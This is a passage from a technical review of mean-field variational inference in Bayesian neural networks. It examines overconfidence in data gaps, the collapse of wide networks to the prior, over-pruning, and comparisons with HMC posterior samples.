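A mean-field network with two or more hidden layers can represent accurate uncertainty, but training may not find a distribution that does so. This can happen because the distribution with the highest ELBO makes poor predictions, or because the optimiser never reaches that distribution. A better optimiser would help only in the second case.

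### Overconfidence at every depth tried

Foong and colleagues returned to their regression problem with two inputs and two clusters of data, this time with ReLU networks of one to ten hidden layers, each with 50 units. At 300 evenly spaced points on the line through both clusters, they computed an overconfidence ratio

$$\gamma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{V}_{\mathrm{GP}}[f(x)]}{\mathbb{V}_{q}[f(x)]}}$$

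where the numerator is the exact predictive variance of the infinite-width Gaussian process and the denominator is that of the trained network. A ratio of 10 means that the network's standard deviation is ten times too small.

With mean-field variational inference, the ratio was often around 10 in the gap and somewhat below 1 at the clusters, and adding layers did not improve it. In another test with five inputs and three hidden layers, mean-field networks again had too little uncertainty between randomly placed clusters, or were as uncertain at the clusters as between them.

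The size of the error depended on the prior. In the main experiment, Foong and colleagues adjusted the prior at each depth so that the network's output had a prior standard deviation of 10 to 15 at the cluster centres. When they repeated the experiment with a narrower prior, the networks were less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data, especially the deeper ones.

### Training from a good starting point

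To test whether the optimiser was the cause, Foong and colleagues started training from a good solution. They first fitted the predictive mean and variance of a network with two hidden layers directly to those of the Gaussian process, for 50,000 steps. A distribution found this way can have a very large divergence from the prior, so they introduced the ELBO gradually, increasing its weight in the loss in steps of 0.1 with 10,000 iterations at each step. They then trained on the ELBO alone for another 100,000 iterations. They drew the data from the Gaussian process prior and used the correct noise level, so the model suited the data.

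The network still lost its in-between uncertainty. Gradient steps that raise the ELBO led away from a good solution, which suggests that the objective is at least part of the cause, as Foong and colleagues conclude. The experiment doesn't show whether some other distribution has both accurate predictions and a high ELBO. Fitting the variance directly does not keep the divergence small, so it may have produced a distribution with the right predictions but an unusually large divergence.

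### A deep network that keeps some uncertainty

Farquhar and colleagues' counterexample is the three-layer network described earlier, which did become more uncertain in the gap of a sine-wave dataset. The two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Foong and colleagues, three hidden layers | Farquhar and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units per layer | 50 | 100 |
| Activation | ReLU | leaky ReLU |
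| Prior standard deviation of a hidden weight | 0.32 | 1 |
| Prior standard deviation of the output | 10 to 15 at the data | roughly 350 at the origin |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Training data | two small clusters | 1,500 points |
| Temperature | 1 | 65, chosen from 0.1 to 100 |

The figure of 350, which is not in their paper, follows from standard normal priors on all the weights and biases, by the same calculation that gives about 1,000 for four layers of 50 units. The target is a sine wave of height 1, so this prior allows functions hundreds of times too large.

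Under the usual convention, a temperature of 65 multiplies the divergence from the prior by 65. This has the same effect as dividing the log-likelihood by 65, so the 1,500 observations count as about 23. The tuned temperature therefore cancels most of the difference in the amount of data. It also means the network does not approximate the posterior of the stated model. Foong and colleagues had set such cases aside, writing that an unreasonable prior and poor inference might together give useful uncertainty that bears little relation to the exact Bayesian prediction.

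The activation function may matter too. *One Simple Trick to Fix Your Bayesian Neural Network* (Tempczyk, Smoczyński and colleagues, 2022) reports that mean-field Gaussians fit the posteriors of ReLU networks poorly, and that leaky ReLUs give posteriors closer to Gaussian and a lower ECE. Neither group varied all these factors one at a time, so we can't tell from these two experiments which factor restored the uncertainty. The temperature is a strong candidate, since Farquhar and colleagues searched over a thousandfold range to find it. Someone without an HMC run for comparison would have had no obvious reason to choose a temperature of 65.

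In his thesis, Farquhar replies that Foong and colleagues studied small networks and little data. Their largest experiment had at most 55 training points, whereas when practitioners use mean-field inference, it is mostly on much larger problems. He also concedes that people rarely use the method in practice, because its results are poor.

Farquhar attributes part of this poor record to the optimiser. A sample from a Gaussian over $D$ weights, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, almost always lies at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from the mean. With 10,000 weights and a standard deviation of 0.1, that distance is 10, and two samples are typically 14 apart. Networks this far apart can have very different losses, which makes the gradient estimates noisy. Farquhar proposes a distribution whose samples stay closer to the mean. Noisy gradients could well explain trouble in large networks,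 but they are a less convincing explanation for Foong and colleagues' result. Their networks were small, training started from a good solution, and each step used the whole dataset and 32 samples of the weights.

### Wide networks and the return to the prior

For one class of networks, we know what the best mean-field distribution looks like when the layers are very wide, so the optimiser plays no part. Coker and colleagues consider networks with $M$ units in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer and $D$ inputs, the network is

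$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, \phi(a_i(x)), \qquad a_i(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} \sum_d u_{id}\, x_d + v_i$$

with a standard normal prior on every weight and bias. The factor $1/\sqrt{M}$ keeps the prior variance of the output stable as the network widens. The activation function $\phi$ must be odd, meaning that $\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$, and its slope must be bounded. Tanh and linear units qualify, and a sigmoid does too if the network has an output bias to absorb its constant offset.

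The theorem applies to networks with any number of layers and a fixed dataset with Gaussian noise of constant variance. As the width $M$ grows, the predictions of the mean-field distribution with the highest ELBO converge to those of the prior, so in the limit they do not depend on the data. The exact posterior instead converges to the posterior of the infinite-width Gaussian process, which fits the data.

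The proof has three steps. The first step shows that any prediction other than the prior mean becomes expensive in a wide network. Because the weights are independent, the expectation of each product is the product of the expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} \sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i]\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(a_i(x))]$$

If a unit's incoming weights have mean zero, its input $a_i$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and an odd activation then averages to zero. So a unit contributes to the mean only if both its incoming and its outgoing weights have non-zero means. The divergence from the prior includes half the sum of all the squared means, which limits how large they can be. For activations with a slope of at most 1, this gives

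$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{1 + \|x\|^2/D}{M}}\;\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Coker and colleagues include an extra factor of 2/3 in this bound, which seems to make it too small, because a network of linear units can reach the bound as written here. For an input with $\|x\|^2 = D$, which is typical of normalised data, a predicted mean of 1 requires a KL divergence of at least 7 nats with 100 units, 71 with 10,000 and 707 with a million.

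Correlated weights can make the same prediction with little divergence from the prior. With linear units and one input, suppose each outgoing weight has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2M}$ with the sum of its unit's incoming weight and bias. The predicted mean at $x = 1$ is then 1, and the total divergence is about a quarter of a nat at any width. The exact posterior has to rely on this kind of dependence. When $\phi$ is odd, flipping the signs of all of a unit's weights leaves the function unchanged, so every weight has a posterior mean of zero and the fit to the data comes entirely from the dependence between weights.

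In the second step, Coker and colleagues show that the best distribution $q^*$ cannot afford a large divergence. The prior itself is a member of the mean-field family, with a divergence of zero, so the ELBO of $q^*$ must be at least as high as the prior's. Rearranging this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p) \le \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log p(D \mid \theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(D \mid \theta)]$$

The first term on the right is bounded above because a Gaussian density with fixed noise has a maximum. The second depends only on the mean and variance of the prior predictions at the data, which converge as the network widens. The divergence therefore stays below a constant that does not depend on the width. For two observations of −1 and 1, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this bound is 200 nats. By the first step, the predicted mean at typical inputs is then at most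 $283/\sqrt{M}$, which goes to zero as $M$ grows.

A similar but longer argument shows that the variance also returns to its prior value. The third step extends this to the whole distribution. With Gaussian noise, the expected log-likelihood depends only on the mean and second moment of the predictions, so the inequality from the second step becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_n \Big( 2|y_n|\, \big|\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[f(x_n)] - \mathbb{E}_p[f(x_n)]\big| + \big|\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[f(x_n)^2] - \mathbb{E}_p[f(x_n)^2]\big| \Big)$$

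Both differences vanish as $M$ grows, so the divergence vanishes too. The divergence between the predictions cannot be larger, so the predictions at any finite set of inputs also converge to those of the prior. For some other likelihoods, including the logistic likelihood used in classification, Coker and colleagues prove convergence only for the mean and variance and leave the rest as a conjecture.

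### How wide is wide enough

In the example with two observations, the bound guarantees a predicted mean within 0.1 of the prior mean only above 8 million units. Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are too loose for networks of ordinary width. In practice the collapse occurred at much smaller widths. When they trained networks with one hidden layer on two observations of −1 and 1, the predicted mean was within about 0.01 of zero at widths above 1,000. On several small datasets, including two from the UCI repository, wider tanh networks were closer to the prior and made worse predictions.

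More data delays the collapse. The ceiling on the divergence grows in proportion to the number of observations $N$, and for a network with $L$ hidden layers, Coker and colleagues state that the mean and variance still return to the prior if

$$\frac{N^{L+1}}{M} \to 0$$

This condition follows from their bound on the mean. Their simplified bound on the second moment, as printed, seems to require $N^{2L+2}/M \to 0$ instead. Ignoring constants, even the weaker condition requires widths far greater than a million units for 1,000 observations with one hidden layer, and far greater than $10^{12}$ with three. An image classifier with tens of thousands of training images and a few thousand units per layer is far too narrow to meet this condition, so the theorem does not show that its mean-field approximation ignores the data.

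The effect of depth is unclear. The bounds become weaker with every layer, which would mean that a deeper network has to be wider before it collapses. That may be a weakness of the proof. For deep linear networks, Coker and colleagues found the exact rate at which the mean can depart from a constant:

$$M^{-L/2}\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)^{(L+1)/2}$$

Keeping this quantity fixed as the network widens requires a divergence that grows as $M^{L/(L+1)}$. At a width of 10,000, this is about 100 nats with one hidden layer and 1,000 with three, so the required divergence increases with depth in linear networks. They also constructed a non-linear case in which the quantity falls only as $M^{-1/2}$ at any depth, so the linear rate does not hold in general. They leave open whether the best mean-field distribution of a deeper network returns to the prior at a smaller or larger width than that of a shallower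 one.

### ReLU networks

The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, and Coker and colleagues prove that it cannot. A ReLU's average output is positive even when its input is symmetric about zero. With one hidden layer and all incoming weights at the prior, that average is

$$h(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \|x\|^2/D}{2\pi}}$$

which is a shallow bowl. Now give each of the $M$ outgoing weights a mean of $1/\sqrt{M}$ and leave everything else at the prior. The predicted mean becomes $h(x)$, and the divergence is half a nat at any width. If the data happen to lie along this curve, the best mean-field distribution fits them better than the prior does, however wide the network is.

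Even so, a bounded divergence keeps the first layer as a whole too close to the prior to change the predicted mean of a wide network, as in the first step of the proof. With one hidden layer, the mean must therefore approach a constant multiple of $h(x)$ plus the output bias. For a very wide mean-field ReLU network of this kind, the mean is a fixed bowl shape, and training can adjust only its height and steepness.

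Coker and colleagues' experiments with ReLU networks gave mixed results. At a width of about four million, their network fitted the dataset built for the counterexample, but on the dataset with two observations its predictions closely resembled the prior. On their other datasets, wider networks were sometimes closer to the prior and sometimes further from it, but they always fitted the data worse.

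*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares ReLU and sigmoid networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units. HMC predicted more accurately than mean-field variational inference for both activations at every width. ReLUs did better than sigmoids in the wider networks, and the paper recommends sigmoids for mean-field inference only where a narrow network is enough. It also estimates that full-covariance variational inference would take at least a hundred times as long as HMC in wider networks, which makes it an impractical way to add the correlations that mean-field inference omits.

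### Over-pruning

At ordinary widths, a mean-field network often fits the data but leaves many of its units unused. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, call this over-pruning. An unused unit's outgoing weights concentrate around zero, so the unit does not affect the output, and the distribution over its incoming weights returns to the prior.

Switching off a unit can greatly reduce the divergence. Take a unit with 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, all with standard normal priors. If fitting the data requires the unit's weights to be accurate to within 0.1, each weight adds at least 1.8 nats to the divergence, or about 180 in total. Switching the unit off leaves only the 4.1 nats needed to hold the outgoing weight within 0.01 of zero. Keeping the unit therefore improves the objective only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than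 about 178 nats. Ordinary network training does not penalize precise weights in this way.

Trippe and Turner found that larger networks prune more and that this pruning makes predictions worse, which suggests that it removes useful units. Simpler models that cannot prune often do better. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021), a workshop version of Coker and colleagues' paper, points out that this conflicts with the usual pattern in deep learning, where very large networks tend to perform best. It traces over-pruning and the return to the prior to the same tension between the two terms of the ELBO.

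However, the two effects can push the predictive variance in opposite directions. A pruned unit adds almost no noise to the output because its outgoing weight is nearly fixed at zero. Fixing a weight this way increases the divergence from the prior, and the total divergence is bounded, so a network with very many units cannot prune them all. Most outgoing weights then stay close to the prior, and their combined noise brings the predictive variance back to its prior value.

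### When the mean and the variance are lost

*The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, October 2026) works out this behaviour exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer. It assumes Gaussian noise, uncorrelated inputs with mean square 1, and the same scaling with width as in Coker and colleagues' theorem. Such a network computes a linear function of its $d$ inputs, so the exact infinite-width posterior is that of ordinary Bayesian linear regression.

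The first result is an extreme form of over-pruning. In the distribution with the highest ELBO, at most one hidden unit has weights with non-zero means. That unit carries the whole predicted mean, and the others contribute only variance. Even this unit goes to zero once

$$M > \frac{\alpha^2 \|R\|^2}{d}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $R$ holds the least-squares coefficients. The threshold grows as the square of the number of observations, which matches the condition $N^{L+1}/M \to 0$ for one hidden layer.

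The variance returns to its prior value at a much smaller width, because it depends on the ratio $\alpha/M$. The table shows the noise-free prediction at $x = 1$, calculated from the paper's equations for one input, a least-squares slope of 1, and 1,000 observations with a noise variance of 1. Exact inference in the infinite-width model gives a mean of 1.00 and a variance of 0.001.

| Hidden units | Mean-field mean | Mean-field variance |
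| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 250,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1.00 |

With 10,000 units, the network predicts the slope fairly well, but its predictions are nearly as uncertain as they were before it saw any data. A user who checked only their accuracy would notice little wrong. Odgers and colleagues found similar excess variance in linear regression with many weights. The mean was always right in that case, but in a network with two layers of weights it eventually becomes wrong too as the width increases.

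Tempering the likelihood with a temperature $T$ below 1 has the same effect as having more data, and several earlier papers recommend lowering $T$ as the network widens. To show what this can repair, the new paper finds the limit of the predictions as $M$ goes to infinity for every schedule of the form $T = \tau/M^c$.

| Schedule | Limiting mean | Limiting variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $c < 1/2$ | prior | prior |
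| $c = 1/2$, with $\tau$ below a threshold | between the prior and least squares | prior |
| $1/2 < c < 1$ | least squares | prior |
| $c = 1$ | least squares | between zero and the prior |
| $c > 1$ | least squares | zero |

No schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance of the true posterior. With $c = 1/2$, one value of $\tau$ gives exactly the posterior mean, but the variance is still that of the prior. With $c = 1$, another value gives the posterior variance, but the mean is then the least-squares solution, as though there were no prior. In simulations with widths up to $2^{28}$, the means and variances approached these limits, though slowly when $c$ was close to 1.

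The failure to recover both the mean and the variance matters less when data are plentiful. The exact posterior mean is $\alpha/(\alpha + d)$ times the least-squares prediction, so in the example with 1,000 observations the two differ by 0.1 per cent. A schedule with $c = 1$ would then give nearly the right mean and, with a suitable $\tau$, the right variance. The conflict is serious when the data are weak and the prior matters, as in the paper's simulation, which used 40 observations, two inputs and a noise variance of 20. There the posterior mean is only half the least-squares prediction.

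*Central Limit Theorem for Bayesian Neural Network trained with Variational Inference* (2024) studies networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of the units, with their sum divided by $M$ instead of $\sqrt{M}$. Plain ELBO training also collapses to the prior in these networks. Related work on such networks weights the divergence in proportion to $1/M$, which keeps the two terms of the ELBO in balance. But the averaged output has almost no prior variance when $M$ is large, so these networks cannot show whether a variational approximation recovers the uncertainty of a wide Bayesian network.

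Coker and colleagues' open questions therefore have only partial answers. The 2026 paper describes the collapse precisely for linear networks with one hidden layer, but leaves non-linear and deeper networks to future work. It also leaves open whether gradient descent reaches the optimum in wide networks. These results do not explain why Foong and colleagues' deep ReLU networks lost their in-between uncertainty, because a linear network cannot have such uncertainty even under exact inference.

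Practitioners meet a milder form of the same problem. In *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues report that large variational networks tend to underfit and that their performance is very sensitive to the prior. To address this, they infer the prior's parameters along with the weights, which gives a tighter ELBO. Coker and colleagues suggest that the common practice of down-weighting the divergence may work because it undoes the excessive pull towards the prior. Farquhar and colleagues gave the divergence more weight in their sine-wave network, using a temperature far above 1, so a temperature that improves the fit of a wide network may not restore uncertainty in a gap in the data.

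## Comparisons with samples from the true posterior

Hinton and van Camp expected learning to settle in a region where the weights are nearly independent. Samples from the exact posterior can show whether such a region exists. HMC can produce these samples for small networks, and one group has used an enormous amount of computation to run it on modern image classifiers. The samples also provide a reference for judging the predictions of deep mean-field networks without assuming infinitely wide layers.

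### Gaussians fitted to HMC samples

Farquhar and colleagues looked for nearly independent weights in networks with one to ten hidden layers. The task, two moons, was to separate two interleaved crescents of points in a plane, with 500 training points. They made the layers narrower as they added more, so every network had about 1,000 weights, not counting biases. At each depth they started HMC at the optimum of a trained mean-field network, discarded the first 10,000 steps and then collected 1,000 samples. They repeated this 20 times with different random seeds.

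A variational Gaussian normally settles on one of the posterior's many regions, so they deliberately studied only one. They fitted mixtures of one to four Gaussians to the samples and kept the main component of the best mixture. This component, $q_{\text{full}}$, has a full covariance, with correlations between layers as well as within them. They then fitted a diagonal Gaussian with the same mean, $q_{\text{diag}}$, and measured what it loses in two ways:

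$$E_W = W(p, q_{\text{diag}}) - W(p, q_{\text{full}}), \qquad E_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{full}} \,\|\, q_{\text{diag}})$$

Here $p$ is the posterior and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far samples from one distribution have to move to become samples from the other. If the weights in the chosen region are uncorrelated, both errors should be zero.

Both were large with one hidden layer and fell rapidly as the networks became deeper, whether the networks used ReLUs, leaky ReLUs or no activation function. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that even narrow deep networks have regions of the posterior that are approximately mean-field. These results are the most direct evidence for their position, because the samples come from the posterior and not from a variational fit.

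### What the two errors measure

The KL error has a closed formula. Let $R$ be the correlation matrix of $q_{\text{full}}$, and let $v_i$ be the variance of weight $i$ under $q_{\text{full}}$ divided by its variance under $q_{\text{diag}}$. Then

$$E_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\frac{1}{2} \log \det R + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \big(v_i - 1 - \log v_i\big)$$

The first term is zero when the weights are uncorrelated, and it grows without limit as one weight approaches an exact linear function of the others. The second term is zero if $q_{\text{diag}}$ has the same variances as $q_{\text{full}}$, which leaves only $-\frac{1}{2}\log\det R$. Farquhar and colleagues don't make clear whether their diagonal fit keeps these variances. They say they chose it to imitate variational inference, so they probably used the smaller variances that variational inference selects, which make the second term positive.

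A smaller KL error does not guarantee better predictions. With the variances that variational inference selects, the two-weight regression from earlier has a KL error of 3.9 nats, and the version with 1,024 weights has an error of 1.1 nats. Yet the mean-field approximation overestimates the predictive variance along the data by a factor of 1.9 with two weights and 20.6 with 1,024. The Wasserstein error has a different weakness, which is that it is in the units of the weights and so shrinks if the posterior becomes narrower, even when the correlations stay the same.

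There are also too few samples. A network with 1,000 weights has about half a million covariances, which 1,000 samples cannot determine. If there are at least as many weights as samples, the sample covariance matrix is singular, and the KL error is infinite unless the software adds something to the diagonal. Even if 900 weights were truly independent, chance correlations among 1,000 independent samples would make the first term more than 300 nats. This noise affects every depth, so it probably did not cause the decline, but it makes the size of the remaining gap hard to interpret.

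The networks' width also changed with depth. The table gives the widths, calculated for a single-output network with a budget of 1,000 weights, and the test accuracy of the HMC samples.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Accuracy, ReLU | Accuracy, leaky ReLU (slope 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 333 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 30 | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 15 | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 13 | 92.7% | 99.7% |
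| 10 | 10 | 74.6% | 99.5% |

Adding the second hidden layer makes the network about eleven times narrower, so the errors could have fallen because of the extra layer or the smaller width. Keeping the width fixed would have separated these effects, although the number of weights would then have grown with depth. The prior over functions also changes, because Farquhar and colleagues used the same prior for each weight at every depth. For ReLU networks, the output's prior standard deviation is therefore roughly 20 with one hidden layer and several thousand with ten.

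The falling accuracy of the ReLU networks suggests that HMC was not sampling the deepest ones properly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the samples may be less reliable beyond about seven layers. This is less of a concern for the leaky ReLU networks, which stayed accurate at every depth, and for the first few layers, where most of the improvement occurred. All 20 runs at each depth also started from the same point, so the differences between them understate the uncertainty in the result.

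### More samples and more regions

In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) drew many more samples, up to 10 million from 10,000 separate chains. In their larger networks, the distribution of a single weight often looked like its prior, especially in the middle layers. Their theory for networks with one hidden layer also predicts that, near the solutions with the smallest weights, the covariance between two weights vanishes as the layer widens.

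The weights in their samples were nevertheless correlated. They compared two networks of different sizes on a small regression dataset and found intricate patterns in both correlation matrices. However, they judged this from plots and did not calculate how much a diagonal Gaussian would lose by ignoring the correlations. They think single weights resemble the prior because the weights can move in many directions without affecting the fit.

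Very small covariances can matter when there are many of them, as in the earlier linear examples. Kobialka and colleagues consider a linear network with one input and $M$ hidden units, and suppose the data fix its slope at $\beta$. Every weight then has mean zero, and the two weights of each unit have a covariance of only $\beta/M$, but these $M$ covariances add up to $\beta$.

A mean-field Gaussian can reproduce the slope without covariances by fitting one region of the posterior, where some weights have means away from zero. Whether a posterior is close to factorised therefore depends on how much of it we consider. Farquhar and colleagues' result concerns one region near a mean-field solution, so it is consistent with correlations across the posterior as a whole.

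### Training with a full covariance

Farquhar and colleagues also trained networks with diagonal (mean-field) and full covariances to compare the two. They used the Iris dataset, where the task is to predict a flower's species from four measurements, with 100 flowers for training and 50 for testing. The networks had one to four hidden layers of four leaky ReLU units. With one hidden layer, the full-covariance network had a lower test NLL, but in deeper networks mean-field matched full covariance.

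The networks are tiny, with 35 parameters at one hidden layer, because full-covariance training is unstable in larger ones. Even at this size, some deeper networks failed to train, so the paper reports the best ten of 100 random seeds for each setting. It describes the result as a comparison of best cases and notes that the small amount of data leaves a broad posterior, which should favour the full covariance.

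The gap could have closed because mean-field improved with depth, as the paper's hypotheses predict, or because the full-covariance networks became harder to optimise. Selecting the best seeds makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out. With only 50 test flowers, a moderate difference would also be hard to detect.

### HMC on an image classifier

The largest direct comparison of mean-field predictions with HMC is in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* The researchers used ResNet-20-FRN, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They replaced the network's ReLUs with a smooth activation function, which helped HMC, and spread the work over 512 TPU devices. They ran three chains, discarding the first 50 samples from each and keeping the next 240. Each sample required about 70,000 passes through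 the training data, so the whole run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The mean-field network took about 800 epochs, including the ordinary training that supplied its starting point.

They compared each method's predictions with those of HMC in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods give the same most likely class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two methods' class probabilities, averaged over images, so 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap. To see how closely HMC matches itself, they compared one chain with the other two. The deep ensemble averages the predictions of 50 ordinary networks trained from different starting points. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is an approximate sampler that needs little compute and adds noise to ordinary training steps.

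| Method | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy | Total variation, corrupted images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One HMC chain against the others | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 0.133 | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 89.3% | 0.214 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 0.220 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 0.245 | 75.4% |
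| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 0.334 | 71.0% |

Mean-field's predictions were closer to HMC's than a single network's were, but further away than those of the ensemble or the sampler. In total variation, mean-field closed about 47 per cent of the gap between a single network and the level of agreement among HMC chains, and the ensemble closed about 65 per cent. This is a poor result for mean-field, because the ensemble does not explicitly approximate a posterior and has no uncertainty around each of its solutions. At least in this network, 20 layers were not enough to make mean-field's predictions match the exact ones.

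Mean-field was nevertheless well calibrated, and it and the deep ensemble had the best calibration of the methods compared. Mean-field's predictions were more confident than those of HMC, which was underconfident on the test images. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the posterior.

The comparison cannot show how much of the error comes from assuming independence. The mean-field Gaussian ignores correlations, but it also covers only one region, while the ensemble covers up to 50. A single Gaussian with correlations, trained in the same way, would have helped separate the effects of these two limitations, but the CIFAR-10 comparison did not include one. The mean-field network's optimiser or its much shorter training may also have added to the error.

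The HMC chains suggest that covering only one region does not fully explain the approximations' errors. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated regions, yet its predictions agreed with those of the other chains better than any approximation's did. For 91 per cent of the predicted class probabilities, one chain captured nearly all of the variation found across the three. So an approximation can capture most of the relevant functions from one connected region, provided that it follows the region's shape.

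The posterior is not Gaussian. When the researchers plotted its density on a plane through three samples from a single HMC chain, the samples appeared to lie in three separate peaks, so even a Gaussian with correlations would miss part of the region. Some weights also had very different distributions in different chains, so HMC had not fully explored the posterior, even after all that computation.

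### Corrupted images

The last two columns of the table come from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption to the test images at five levels of severity. On these images, HMC had the lowest accuracy of all the methods, slightly below a single ordinary network and 4.5 points below mean-field. The approximations therefore did better than the posterior itself. The researchers suggest that earlier gains by Bayesian methods on corrupted images may be a sign of poor approximation.

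Their proposed explanation is that HMC samples fit the training data less closely than an ordinary trained network does, and that averaging many samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. They tested this with a small network on handwritten digits. At one level of added noise, the ordinary network classified nearly 60 per cent of the digits correctly and a single HMC sample only about 20 per cent. Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.001, which concentrates it on weights that fit the training data well, removed this difference.

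HMC was better than the deep ensemble at recognising unfamiliar images. The researchers used prediction confidence to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those of two other datasets, and HMC did slightly better on one and clearly better on the other. They did not report this test for mean-field.

Mean-field variational inference is more accurate than HMC on corrupted images. That might be a good reason to use it to classify blurred photographs, but it isn't evidence that independent weights are enough to approximate the posterior.

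### Depth and coverage on a small regression task

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found results more favourable to deep mean-field networks. They fitted networks with one to six hidden layers of 20 units to 500 noisy points from the curve $\sin(10x)\,x^2$. They scored each network by its error and its coverage, the share of test values that fall within its 95 per cent intervals.

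With ReLUs, the error and coverage of mean-field both improved with depth. HMC's results with ReLUs got worse with depth, and its running time grew more than fifteenfold between one layer and six. In a harder version of the experiment, the networks were trained on the middle of the curve and tested on the two ends. HMC's coverage fell almost to zero in wide networks, and mean-field with ReLUs had better coverage with much less computation.

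If the model is right, exact inference should not perform so much worse than an approximation. Sheinkman and Wade suggest that their HMC chains may have mixed poorly, which is plausible because the posterior has many regions and their runs collected at most 4,000 samples. If so, HMC was not a reliable reference for the true posterior in the deeper networks.

The exact posterior may also have been overconfident. The prior on the noise level is a half-normal distribution with parameter 0.001, while the noise in the data has parameter 0.25. If both numbers are standard deviations, the most probable noise level given the 500 points would be only about 0.07 for a network that fits the curve perfectly. With so little assumed noise, the intervals for the curve would be too narrow. The mean-field networks used the same prior, but the excess variance near the data that Odgers and colleagues found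 in linear models would partly offset this by widening the intervals. Better coverage therefore does not show that mean-field was closer to the exact posterior.

Part of the improvement with depth may come from the training procedure. The mean-field networks with one or two hidden layers needed a random starting point, while those with three to six needed to start at the prior mean. Sheinkman and Wade also gave the deeper networks proportionally more training steps.

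Their experiments with ensembles bear on the problem of covering a single region. They trained the same mean-field network, with one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units, from ten random starting points and averaged the predictions. The variance of such an average is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of network $k$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The second term adds the disagreement between regions, while the weights within each network remain independent. Averaging improved the accuracy and especially the uncertainty, even at the ends of the curve. Stacking, which chooses the weight of each network by its estimated performance on held-out points, did about as well. A third scheme, which concentrated nearly all the weight on the best network, lost most of the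 benefit.

At least some of the missing uncertainty in this example therefore came from fitting only one region. The same averaging did not improve HMC. One HMC run took as long as 35 mean-field runs, so an ensemble of ten mean-field networks is an improvement that takes fairly little computation. But Sheinkman and Wade did not compare it with an ensemble of ten ordinary networks, so it is unclear how much the mean-field part helps.

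### Newer samplers and larger networks

Recent samplers need far less compute than the HMC run on CIFAR-10. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling should replace variational inference as the main approach to Bayesian deep learning. They report that sampling, when started from an ordinarily trained network, takes about as long as the training did.

One of their comparisons comes close to separating the effect of covering many regions of the posterior from the effect of following the shape of one. They used a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on a regression dataset with about 1,500 observations. A single chain of 1,000 samples, started from one trained network, gave a better test NLL than mean-field variational inference or a Laplace approximation. An ensemble of ordinary networks needed 35 members to match it. The chain started in one region, and the mean-field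 Gaussian is also centered in one, so the chain's advantage probably comes from following the posterior's shape there. The comparison does not show whether correlations or non-Gaussian features matter more.

*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) tests a new sampler, pSMILE, on larger networks. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 of 11.2 million parameters, pSMILE had an NLL of 0.26, against 0.30 for a deep ensemble. According to Sommer and Rügamer, it also beat variational inference and the Laplace approximation. On a 22-million-parameter vision transformer, pSMILE and the ensemble were equally accurate, but pSMILE had an NLL of 0.77, against 0.99 for the ensemble.

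Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in networks of this size and that sampling is also approximate. Their preferred samplers also skip the accept-or-reject step that corrects HMC, because it rejects too many samples in high dimensions. These results show that sampling can predict better than variational inference in networks with millions of weights, but they do not provide an exact posterior to compare with a mean-field fit. Sommer and Rügamer also develop such samplers, and Sommer co-wrote the pSMILE study.

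Predicting with the samples is also slow. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with an ordinary network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores.

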